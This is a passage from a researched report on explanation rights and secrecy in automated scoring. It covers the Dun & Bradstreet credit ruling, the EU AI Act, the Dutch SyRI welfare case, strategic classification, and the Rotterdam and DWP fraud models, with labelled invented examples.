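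Buyer and supplier should agree on a pass mark in advance. For live face recognition, British police guidance suggests fewer than one false alert per 1,000 people in most situations. A contract could require the software to meet this limit for the worst-affected group, at the threshold and watchlist size the force will use, and let the force withdraw without penalty if it fails. The contract should also specify how many people from each group the test must include. Otherwise, a supplier could pass because the test was too small to detect a difference.

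The contract also has to cover updates. NEC typically releases a new version of its algorithm every year, and any of these could change the error rates. Old software is a risk too. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the version of Cognitec's software in the national database dated from 2020, and the company had updated it several times since. A buyer should have the right to receive new versions and test each one before installing it.

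The buyer's permission to publish test results is as important as its permission to test. The contract should let the buyer publish the product's name, version, settings and error rates for each group, and give regulators the full report by a fixed date. The laboratory's published reports on NEC, Cognitec, Idemia and Corsight contain this kind of information without revealing how the companies trained their software.

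Training data may still matter if a test finds bias and the buyer wants to know the cause, or if someone suspects that the test photographs were in the training set. For these cases, the contract can give an independent expert confidential access to the data and let the buyer see the expert's conclusions. Jain could have answered more of the court's questions with such access.

A research funder can set similar conditions in its grant agreement. For iBorderCtrl, the agency could have required error rates for each group and an ethics report with a public part and a confidential annex. The public part would have covered the tool's purpose, the people it might harm, its error rates and the reviewers' conclusions. The technical design would have gone in the annex. Breyer could then have read the ethical findings without suing, and the companies would have kept their designs secret.

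## Credit scoring: the Dun & Bradstreet ruling on explanations and trade secrets

Patrick Breyer asked for documents about a technology that had made no decision about him. EU law entitles people to more information when a company refuses them on the basis of an automated score, because they need it to contest the refusal. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on how much the company must explain and what happens when it claims that the explanation is a trade secret.

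### A refusal over ten euros a month

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified as CK, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit assessments, had scored CK automatically and found her creditworthiness too low.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the automated decision about her. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to this information. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from adding to what it had already told her. In particular, it claimed protection for its calculation logic and exact data sources, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ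 judgement on credit scoring*.

Dun & Bradstreet had provided her with only a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score indicated very good credit, so it could hardly explain why the operator had refused her.

An Austrian court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019. The decision became final, but the company sent CK nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, thought the company had done enough, so CK sued again. The second court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court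 asked the EU judges whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

*How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it to accept or refuse someone. The EU court had already established this in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A scoring company whose clients nearly always follow its scores would therefore not be helped by arguing that it only supplies a number and the client makes the decision. The US Department of Homeland Security usually makes a similar argument, that a tool merely supports a human decision.

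### What the company has to explain

The judges started with the word "meaningful", whose meaning varies between the GDPR's language versions. The Dutch text stresses usefulness, the Romanian relevance, and the Polish importance. The English and German words can mean either that people can understand the information or that it has some value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation must be both understandable and informative.

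The judges then considered the purpose of the information. Someone subject to a fully automated decision may express a view, contest the decision and have a human look at it, but these rights are not much use to a person who does not know the reasons for the decision. The judges concluded that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced.

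The company must explain, concisely and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must also be able to understand how the company used them. The company has this duty even when its model is complicated.

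The words "actually applied" in effect require explanations to be faithful. A company that explains a neural network through a simplified imitation would presumably have to show that the imitation gives the right reasons for the person being assessed. In CK's case, the judges held that if the real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described, the company had to explain how it reached the real one. CK was also entitled to see that assessment.

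The expert's formula would not have been enough, because the judges held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. Their objection was unrelated to secrecy, so a company that sent a customer its entire algorithm would have given away its product without meeting its obligation.

The judges suggested counterfactual explanations as one way to meet the duty to explain. For profiling like CK's, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. This supports the 2017 proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, but the judges left the decision to the national court. A counterfactual on its own can leave out facts that the model used, so a careful company would list those as well.

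The explanation does not have to contain everything the person may want to check. Under a separate part of the same GDPR article, people can obtain a copy of their data and check that the data is correct. A short letter can give the reasons and offer the records behind them.

### Three letters about one score

Suppose a scoring company gives phone customers up to 100 points, and an operator refuses anyone with fewer than 50. One applicant has a score of 35. (The company, its scorecard and the letters are invented.)

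| Fact | The applicant | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid bills on record | One | 10 | 40 |
| Time at current address | Seven months | 5 | 30 |
| Age | 23 | 5 | 10 |
| How reliably people in the district pay | Fairly reliably | 15 | 20 |

With no unpaid bill, she would have had 65 points. Two years at her address would have earned her 20 points instead of 5, bringing her to 50. Full points for both age and district would have brought her to only 45.

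The company could write, "We assessed your creditworthiness using socio-demographic factors, which we weighted equally. Your score did not meet our client's requirements." This explanation, which is close to what CK received, is too vague. It is also false, because equal weighting would give each fact a maximum of 25 points. A competitor would learn nothing from it, but the applicant, who may have paid the bill months ago, would learn nothing either.

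This letter would probably meet the standard: "Your score is 35 out of 100, and the phone company accepts customers with 50 or more. We add up points for four facts: an unpaid bill from March, your seven months at your current address, your age, and how reliably people in your district pay their bills. The unpaid bill counted most against you. The company would have accepted you without it, or if you had lived at your address for two years. Your age and district made less difference. You can ask to see and correct these records, or have a person review the decision."

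The applicant can now look for a receipt. She can also object to being judged by her neighbours' bills, which she could not have done if the letter had mentioned only the unpaid bill. A competitor who sees the letter learns the four inputs and the pass mark, and that clearing one unpaid bill is worth at least 15 points. If the letter also said that she would have had 65 points with the bill cleared, the competitor would know that the bill was worth exactly 30. The applicant loses almost nothing if that number is left out. A competitor could still combine many letters, much as attackers use counterfactuals to copy a model, but would have to find a refused customer for each one.

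A third letter might enclose the table of points for every possible answer, the statistics behind it, and the scores of 500 other customers. The competitor could then offer the same score the next day. The applicant could probably follow this table because it has only four lines, but she could not follow a model that combined 200 inputs. The other 500 customers would also lose some privacy so that she could check one decision.

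The company should test its letters before sending them. It could take 1,000 past refusals, change the fact identified in each letter, and rescore the applications with the same version of the model. If 970 now reach 50 points, the other 30 letters contain a false statement. The company can run this test without giving outsiders access to the model, and the results would be useful evidence if somebody complained.

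### How an authority checks a secret

The applicant may doubt even the second letter, and the company may refuse to show her its table. Under the ruling, the company does not have the last word on whether to withhold it. The dispute goes through several steps:

1. The company hands the material it considers protected to the data protection authority or the court.
2. The authority or court examines it. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and has had reasonable protection from its owner. Something any competitor could look up does not qualify.
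3. The authority or court weighs the applicant's need for the information against the company's interest in secrecy. Where it can, it should choose a way of informing her that does not harm anyone else's rights.
4. It decides how much she may see. That may be all of the disputed material or only part of it, but the outcome should not be that she receives no information at all.

The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might have done.

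In the invented case, the authority's technician enters the applicant's four facts and gets 35. Removing the bill gives 65, and changing the time at her address to two years gives 50, so the letter is accurate. The technician then recalculates the scores of 200 other customers and compares them with the stored ones. If all 200 match, the company has been using this table for everyone and did not draw it up for the inspection. If 30 do not, there is probably another input or an older version that the company has not disclosed. Without revealing how many points each fact is worth, the authority can tell the applicant that her letter is accurate or, if she had received the vague letter, that the "equal weighting" was untrue.

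The GDPR gives these authorities access to all the information they need and binds their staff to professional secrecy, even after they leave. Fear of competitors is therefore a weak reason for a company to withhold its model from the authority.

This solution suits CK better than it would have suited Breyer. CK wanted to contest a decision, and an official who reads the secret material can do part of that work for her. Confidential review would not have given Breyer the public debate about lie detectors that he wanted.

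Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The judges held that the GDPR rules this out, because a member state cannot fix the result of the balancing in advance.

### Does case-by-case balancing work?

A post on Oxford University's law faculty blog (2025) warns that trade secrets could undermine the oversight of AI, because investigators' needs must be weighed against constitutionally protected commercial confidentiality. CK's case supports this concern. She won a final judgment in 2019, and more than five years later she had an answer on points of law that the Vienna court still had to apply. Very few people would persist for so long over €10 a month, so a company that claims secrecy can reasonably expect most customers to give up.

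CK would also have trouble disputing evidence that only a judge had seen. The Vienna court asked what rights she should have in that situation. The EU judges did not list any, but they accepted that a court may give her protected material, in full or in part, if she needs it for an effective legal remedy. The EU's trade secrets directive contains a possible model. In lawsuits over stolen secrets, a court can limit access to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers.

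The reply to critics of case-by-case balancing is that any fixed rule would be worse. Austria's rule favoured the company almost every time. The opposite rule would make a small scoring firm disclose its only valuable product whenever it refused somebody. Balancing also applies only to the disputed material, and the company owes the basic explanation whether or not it has trade secrets.

This reply is persuasive for an individual refusal but less so for a pattern of refusals, because an authority that examines one applicant's score will not discover whether the scorecard is unfair to everyone who has recently moved. An authority could reduce both problems by testing the whole scorecard for bias while it has access to the company's table, and by applying its decision about which parts are secret to later complaints.

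In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, asked for official guidelines to speed up explanations. Companies would explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. A company that thought it owed no explanation would have to say why within a short, fixed time, and the customer could take an unsatisfactory answer to a regulator. The proposals concern the EU's AI Act, which contains a second right to an explanation. BEUC argues that the court's reasoning in CK's case applies to that right too.

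### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Most of the duties in the AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation, concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including judging people's creditworthiness and many uses in policing, migration and employment. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system, from deployers, who use it. In the phone example, the scoring company would normally be the provider and the operator the deployer.

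The credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The bank's fraud model from the earlier examples might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, even though the bank usually refuses a loan when the model flags the application. If the fraud officers nearly always follow the model, applicants would still have a good argument for an explanation under the GDPR.

The European Commission's *Article 86* lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer if a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the decision's main elements and the system's role in it. The right does not extend to AI in critical infrastructure, and other laws can restrict it further.

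The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, it may therefore have little practical effect. But unlike the GDPR's right, it does not depend on a decision being automated. If a loan officer reads a credit score, a payslip and a letter from the applicant's employer, and genuinely weighs all three, the GDPR right may not apply, but Article 86 would still require the bank to explain what the score contributed to the decision.

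The deployer may find this hard because the provider knows the model. An applicant might also have to ask different companies for explanations, since the scoring company can owe one under the GDPR while the deployer owes one under the AI Act. The deployer should settle in its contract who will write the explanation and who will answer for its accuracy.

### What deployers learn, and what they must assess

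The provider must give deployers instructions that help them interpret the system's output. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, these include the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. They also cover the system's ability to explain its output "where applicable", and its performance for particular groups "when appropriate". Those qualifications give a provider some room to leave out the information an ethical reviewer would look for.

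The instructions thus cover security and explainability in one document, which is convenient for an assessor but also creates a new way for information to leak. A list of the conditions that weaken a system's defences would interest an attacker, and a popular product may have hundreds of deployers who receive it. A provider could reasonably include the tested level and the precautions in the instructions, and share the details of successful attacks only with assessors and authorities.

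A high-risk AI system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and amendments of July 2026 repeated it in the AI Act to make it more visible. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendments in full. The rule avoids testing the same defences twice. It does not cover accuracy, transparency or bias, so a certificate of this kind gives a buyer no evidence about any of them.

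Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system. Springlex's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024) lists them as public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone using AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The phone operator is a private company selling phones, but it would have to do an assessment because it uses a credit score.

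The amendments allow deployers to refer to their data protection impact assessment, or copy parts of it, where it already covers what the rights assessment requires. The digital rights network EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) warns that this shortcut could reduce the rights assessment to data protection risks. South Wales Police's data protection assessment was deficient, and copying it would have repeated its faults in the rights assessment. The phone operator's data protection assessment might confirm that the district figures are accurate and stored securely, but someone would still have to ask whether it is fair to refuse a reliable payer because her neighbours do not pay reliably.

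Another amendment makes that question easier to investigate. Providers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, and the amendment extended this permission to deployers and to providers of other systems. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the company must first consider whether synthetic or anonymised data would do. It must also restrict access to the data, not pass them on, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The permission does not oblige these newly included companies to look for bias.

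### What authorities obtain and what the public can see

Everyone who applies the AI Act must respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. The European Commission's *Recital 167* mentions trade secrets, public and national security, criminal proceedings and classified information. As in CK's case, the law lets officials see much more than the public can.

The July amendments clarify that a body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality authority, can request documents from the market surveillance authority that enforces the Act. The market surveillance authority must provide them without undue delay, obtaining them from the company if necessary. The equality body keeps any power it already has to ask the company directly. An expert on discrimination could therefore read the scorecard's test results without the company having to publish them, if the equality body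 knows the system exists and has a reason to ask.

The EU database of high-risk systems is meant to help with the first of these. Providers must register their systems, and public authorities must also register their use of them. But systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section closed to the public, according to the European Commission's *Article 49*. Only specific national authorities will be able to view those entries, according to the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database. *Annex II*, an annotated copy of the registration form by the civil liberties group Statewatch, marks several fields that do not apply to these systems.

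The public learned from the American inventory that Mobile Fortify's impact assessment was unfinished, but journalists could not see an equivalent European entry. Publishing each such system's purpose, the authority using it and the date of its rights assessment would reveal little to an attacker.

Providers can also exempt a system on the high-risk list if they conclude that it poses no significant risk. They still have to register it, in a shorter form since July, and document their reasoning, which authorities can request. This is a better safeguard than the American system, which lets agencies reclassify a tool and erase its entries, but the provider still makes the first assessment of its own product.

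### When the rules apply

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendments, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them. The legislators' reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| What | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Classification, transparency to deployers, cybersecurity and rights assessments for Annex III uses, such as credit, policing and migration | 2 December 2027 |
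| The same high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| The right to an explanation (Article 86) and registration (Article 49) | Formally since 2 August 2026, but they depend on the postponed classification |
| Annex III systems already on the market by 2 December 2027 | Only after a significant change to their design |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if they are older and unchanged |

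The third row is awkward because the amendments postponed the sections of the Act that define high-risk systems but did not change the dates of Articles 86 and 49. A person could try to invoke Article 86 today, but the deployer would reply that no system legally counts as high-risk under Annex III until December 2027. The deployer would probably be right, but a court may have to confirm it.

The exemption for older systems could matter for longer than the delay. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system that reaches the market before the deadline comes under the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model if its design stays the same. A company that launches a credit score in November 2027 could keep selling it to private clients for years without meeting the requirements,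 while a rival that launches in January 2028 would have to meet them from the start. Scoring companies retrain their models regularly, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether regulators treat retraining as a substantial modification.

In the meantime, banks can prepare with BSI's test criteria for finance, which cover many of the same topics. Customers denied a loan or a phone contract because of an automated score can already use the GDPR right that CK established, without waiting for the AI Act.

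## Welfare fraud scoring: the Dutch SyRI case and the fear of gaming

Companies that refuse to explain credit scores usually cite trade secrecy, while governments that refuse to explain welfare fraud scores argue that people who knew how the model worked could evade it. The Dutch government made this argument in court in 2020 and lost, but the judges did not decide whether it was true. How far it is true depends on which facts a model uses and who is trying to evade it.

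### How SyRI selected people

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, combined records from different public bodies and looked for signs of welfare, tax and labour fraud. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how it worked:

1. Two or more bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, asked the social affairs minister to run SyRI on a project. All the projects so far had targeted "problem districts".
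2. A separate agency joined their records, replaced names and addresses with codes, and ran the risk model.
3. The model gave points for each risk indicator it found, with more points for rarer ones. A total that reached a fixed cut-off was a potential hit.
4. The agency decoded the hits and sent them to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who decided which people were worth investigating.
5. The minister sent the participating bodies a "risk report" on each of those people, and kept it for up to two years.

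The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts and education. The judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that would fall outside these categories. The government gave the example of someone who receives benefit as a single person and a healthcare allowance as a married person.

A security assessor would approve of many of SyRI's safeguards, including coded names, deletion deadlines and duties of confidentiality. But the government did not tell people that it had scored them or issued a report about them, and they could find out only by asking to see the register.

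### What the judges could not check

The government kept secret the risk model, its indicators and the data used in each project, arguing that citizens could otherwise adjust their behaviour. A coalition of civil rights groups sued, and a trade union federation joined them. On 5 February 2020, the court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

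The judges agreed with the government that fraud was a serious problem, that the state should use new technology against it, and that risk profiles are not unlawful in themselves. The government described SyRI's model as a simple decision tree, while the claimants suspected that it learned patterns by itself. The judges assumed for the sake of the case that SyRI did not use such methods at the time, but said they could not verify the government's description. They also could not see how the inspectorate had validated the model.

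The judges were also concerned that SyRI might link fraud to poverty or an immigrant background, and they could not tell whether the safeguards prevented this. The analysts' check did not reassure them, because how the analysts made the final selection was also secret. They found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report.

Even so, the court did not order the government to disclose the model. It held that the law failed without insight into the model "or at least without further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight". A secret model might therefore be lawful if an independent reviewer examined it properly. SyRI had no such reviewer. The committee advising the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud, and its advice was not binding. The government had carried out a data protection impact assessment for the legislation as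 a whole but none for the individual projects, though there had been only five.

### Three inputs, one of which people can game

Suppose a welfare office has 10,000 claimants, 300 of whom are committing fraud. Of these, 200 also draw a student grant, which rules out the benefit. The other 100 claim as single people at one address while living with a partner at another. The office investigates anyone with 50 points or more. (The office and its figures are invented, but a Dutch project in 2005 did check claimants' living arrangements against water companies' records.)

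| Input | Points | How a claimant could lose the points |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 20 | No way to do so |
| Student grant on record | 50 | Give up the grant or the benefit, which ends the fraud |
| Very low water use at the registered address | 30 | Leave a tap running |

Of the 100 people with an undeclared partner, 20 are under 30 and use very little water. Another 380 claimants under 30 are honest but also use very little water, perhaps because they save it or spend weeks at a time caring for a parent. While the table is secret, the office investigates these 400 people and the 200 with student grants. In these 600 investigations, it finds 220 of the 300 frauds.

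The office then publishes the table. Claimants can't change their age, and those with student grants can avoid detection only by giving up one of the payments, which would end the fraud. But the 20 with undeclared partners run a tap to raise their recorded water use, drop to 20 points and disappear from the list. The office loses only these 20 detections, all through the water input.

Low water use was a poor sign of fraud anyway. To find those 20 people, the office had to investigate 380 honest ones. That is still better than chance, since 400 random checks among the claimants without a student grant would find only about four frauds. But critics could reasonably question whether a 5% success rate justifies a home visit, and they can't do so if the table is kept secret.

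Some inputs are good evidence of fraud even though they are easy to change. If 60 claims under different names came from the same phone, a gang would probably be behind them, and it could avoid detection by buying more phones. The welfare office therefore has a strong reason to keep that input secret, but it should justify secrecy for each input separately instead of claiming it for the whole model.

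### What a gang could do with the whole table

Defenders of secrecy reasonably reply that people can exploit combinations and thresholds even when they cannot change any single input. Suppose a gang files 100 false claims under stolen identities, all registered at empty flats with very low water use. If 40 of the identities belong to people under 30, the office flags those 40 claims. A gang that has read the table will use only older identities, which score 30 points each, and so avoid every flag without changing anyone's age or water use.

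A threshold can also weaken an input that fraudsters could seemingly evade only by ending the fraud. If the office gave points for undeclared income above €200 a month, a fraudster who knew the limit could keep the amount to €190 and continue a smaller fraud unnoticed.

This is a strong argument for keeping the points, cut-offs and combinations secret. It is a much weaker argument for hiding that age is an input, and it hardly justifies hiding the share of investigations that turn out to be groundless.

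### When it pays to reveal the rules

Researchers call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game between two players. The Jury chooses a rule for classifying people, and the Contestant, who knows the rule, can spend money or effort to change some of the facts. The Jury tries to classify the Contestant correctly according to the original facts.

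Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone with a true credit score of at least 600, and anyone can add up to 20 points by opening credit cards they do not need. If the lender publishes its rule, it can set the pass mark at 620. Someone with a true score of 605 can then reach 625 and get the loan, while someone at 595 can reach only 615. If the lender hides the rule, only some applicants will know the trick. A pass mark of 620 would then reject an applicant at 605 who does not know it, and a pass mark of 600 would accept an applicant at 595 who does. Publishing the rule therefore classifies people more accurately, though it leads applicants to open cards they do not need. No pass mark would work for the water input, because people can run a tap for as long as necessary.

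Several later papers support openness in more general settings. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) finds that a decision-maker may do better by revealing its rule completely than by hiding it. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), people who cannot see the current rule respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. Hiding the rule can multiply the bound on the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ reflects the weight people give to earlier rules. If γ is 0.9, the bound is ten times as high. The decision-maker does worse because it can no longer predict how people will respond.

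Secrecy also tends not to last. Hardt and colleagues warn that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from the results, much as attackers copy a model from its answers. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) adds that people who face a hidden rule try to learn it and then game it. This can take little sophistication. The British First-tier Tribunal's decision in *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026) describes five people who made false benefit claims worth £53.9 million. When the authorities rejected a claim, the fraudsters kept trying until one succeeded.

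*Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (2016) argues that even a completely honest designer has strong incentives not to publish an algorithm, because publishing it can let people game it. Hardt and colleagues also accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary for good results.

According to *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023), transparency can help because the decision-maker and the people it classifies partly share interests. An honest claimant wants the welfare office to classify her correctly, but a gang with 100 stolen identities wants the office to misclassify its claims. The findings therefore apply to fraud only to a limited extent, and they give the office little reason to show such a gang its cut-offs.

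### The model Rotterdam handed over

SyRI's secrecy prevented anyone outside the government from testing it. Rotterdam, which also used fraud scoring, eventually let journalists test its model. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports describes in *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) how it sent more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries. Most authorities refused, citing the risk of fraud or the need to protect proprietary technology. Of the dozens of cities the newsroom contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code, and the city later shared the model too.

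From 2017 to 2021, the city used the model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring ones each year. The model combined 500 small decision trees and used 315 inputs. Some investigations involved only bank statements, but in others inspectors visited people's homes and reportedly counted their toothbrushes.

Rotterdam refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of each input instead. As Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, the code behind the charts contained the individual records, without names or postcodes, so the city had inadvertently disclosed the data. The journalists restricted access to the records and decided to delete them after publication.

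They ran two kinds of test. The simple one compared the scores of real groups, such as men and women. For the controlled one, they made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. Nothing else differed, so any gap had to come from the model's use of gender. In both tests, they counted how many people scored above the cutoff for the top tenth of the training data.

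| Comparison | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poor Dutch and good Dutch | Controlled | 2.2 times as likely to be flagged |
| Women and men | Controlled | 1.25 times as likely |
| People with and without money problems | Simple | More than twice as likely |
| Parents' share of the high-risk group | Simple | 1.7 times their share of the data |
| The same, changing only parenthood | Controlled | 1.09 times the expected share |
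| A migrant mother and a single Dutch man | Controlled, several inputs changed | More than five times as likely |

The results for parents show why both tests matter. The model flagged parents much more often, but mostly because of other facts about them.

The city's evaluation had found the model only 50% more accurate than random selection. Random checks found some irregularity in about 21% of cases, so a 50% improvement would raise that to around 32%. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed the results, called the model "essentially random guessing". Age was by far the model's most important input, and younger people scored higher. Yet the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

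These tests could not show whether the model was wrong more often about some groups. The journalists did not know who in the data had committed fraud, so they could not tell a biased score from one that reflected a real difference. Changing one fact at a time can also create unlikely profiles, such as a parent over 60 with a small child.

Rotterdam accepted the findings and said its own tests had produced similar results. The city had changed the model's inputs four times before suspending it in 2021. Its code contained a script to check for bias, but nobody had used it. According to an article published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, government-backed auditors had also criticised the city because people could not find out whether the model had flagged them.

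We can learn little about gaming from the release, because the model was already out of use. But the inputs suggest that the danger was limited. Claimants cannot change their age, and learning Dutch takes years. They could easily change how often they emailed the city, which the model also counted, but that seems like weak evidence of fraud. Rotterdam declined to share details of the replacement model it was developing.

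### Britain's model for benefit advances

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used machine learning since 2021 to check requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. An advance is a loan that covers living costs until the first regular payment. The model refers risky requests to an official, who decides whether to pay. Officials also receive some low-risk requests and do not know which ones the model flagged.

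DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, published in July 2025, is a fairness assessment covering the previous financial year. It compared how often the model referred people in different groups and how often those referrals were correct, meaning that the official refused to pay. In the table, 1 means the same rate as the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Referral rate | Share of referrals that were correct |
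|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People aged 66 and over were referred at 49 times the rate of the comparison group, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

A referral of a foreign national was about as likely to be correct as any other, which is a partial defence of the model. But if the model referred 20 of every 1,000 UK nationals, 10 of them wrongly, then at the published ratios it would refer about 45 of every 1,000 foreign nationals, 23 of them wrongly. An honest foreign applicant would be more than twice as likely to face a check as an honest UK applicant. If the same starting figures applied to people aged 35 to 44, the model would wrongly refer about 40 of every 1,000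 people aged 55 to 65, four times as many.

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination, kept the model running and promised to retrain it. In its defence, the harm is usually much smaller than in Rotterdam. Half of the flagged applicants whose requests were approved received their money within a day of asking, and a refusal does not end the underlying benefit claim. The department also found the model about three times as effective as random selection.

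The benefit is small too. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that officials then refused. The department did not say whether this exceeded the model's cost.

The assessment also left out every characteristic that British equality law protects except age, because too few of the people flagged had answered the department's optional equality questions. Amnesty International told MPs that this may have made the system "untestable for discrimination". The department could ask a sample of applicants to answer the questions for research, separately from their claims.

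### What the department withheld

In December 2025, DWP published a transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, but withheld 17 fields under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects the prevention and detection of crime. The withheld fields include the model's name and version, how often officials use it, how the department cleans the data, and whether the training data are complete and representative.

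Some of these redactions are reasonable, since details of data storage could help someone break in. The redaction on representative data is harder to defend. In Rotterdam, that information revealed the shortage of young people in the data. A gang might conceivably use it to look for groups that are poorly represented, but the department had already published something more useful to them, a fairness table showing that the model refers people who report an illness only about a third as often as others. Anyone can report an illness, though this might not work, because the table does not prove that illness is an input. Still, if the department could safely publish that figure, it is hard to see why it had to hide the name of the model.

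Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that people can appeal when an authority refuses a freedom of information request but not when it redacts a transparency record. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, Big Brother Watch complains that the department now withholds information it used to disclose. The group wants the department to stop using any model with unexplained disparities.

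Its head of research, Jake Hurfurt, had asked in 2022 for the data protection impact assessments of the department's fraud models. The department released the assessments with heavy redactions. In the one for the advances model, DWP explained that it had not consulted the public because doing so could show fraudsters what data and controls it used.

On 3 March 2026, the First-tier Tribunal dismissed Hurfurt's appeal. It accepted that criminals would change their behaviour if they knew where the department was looking, just as a thief avoids places with cameras. A departmental witness said that organised groups were the main concern because they work faster and on a larger scale. Disclosure might deter some individuals, but gangs would try to exploit it. This matches the difference between a claimant who runs a tap to change their water use and a gang that chooses which identities to use.

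There was little evidence that disclosure had ever caused fraud. The department offered two criminal cases, and the tribunal saw no suggestion in either that the fraudsters had used information from the department or knowledge of how it processed data. The tribunal relied partly on common sense and partly on evidence it heard in private, which Hurfurt could not challenge.

The tribunal also criticised the documents for mixing risks to the department's systems with risks to the people whose data it held. It thought that separating the two by then would leave only meaningless fragments. During the hearing, the department released some risk scores and text that it could separate from security matters. If officials had put the ethical findings and the security details in separate documents from the start, the department could probably have given Hurfurt much more of what he wanted without helping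 fraudsters.

### A reviewer who saw the secret model

The Hague judges had suggested that other safeguards could make up for secrecy, and a British watchdog has tried one by inspecting a model in confidence. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in the UK, looked into complaints that the advances model discriminated by nationality. Its officials visited the department and examined confidential information. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), which the IMA published on 6 August, reported that neither nationality nor anything similar was a risk factor in the model. The IMA was satisfied with the safeguards and took no further action.

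This is better than SyRI, where nobody independent checked a project before it went ahead. But a model can treat foreigners differently without using their nationality, as the invented bank's fraud model did through address history. The department's figures show that the model refers foreign nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, and the IMA's public statement does not explain why. The IMA could have asked the department to remove the inputs most closely linked to nationality, one at a time, and measure how the gap changed. It could then have published the size of the remaining gap without naming any inputs.

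## Language models: who may see the reasoning and the test results

The officials who inspected the British benefits model could find out which risk factors it used. A large language model, such as Claude or the GPT models behind ChatGPT, works with billions of numbers and has no list of factors to inspect. The nearest thing to an explanation is often its chain of thought, the reasoning that many of these models write before they answer. The companies behind the strongest models now hide most of that text, and the US government has decided to test such models in secret.

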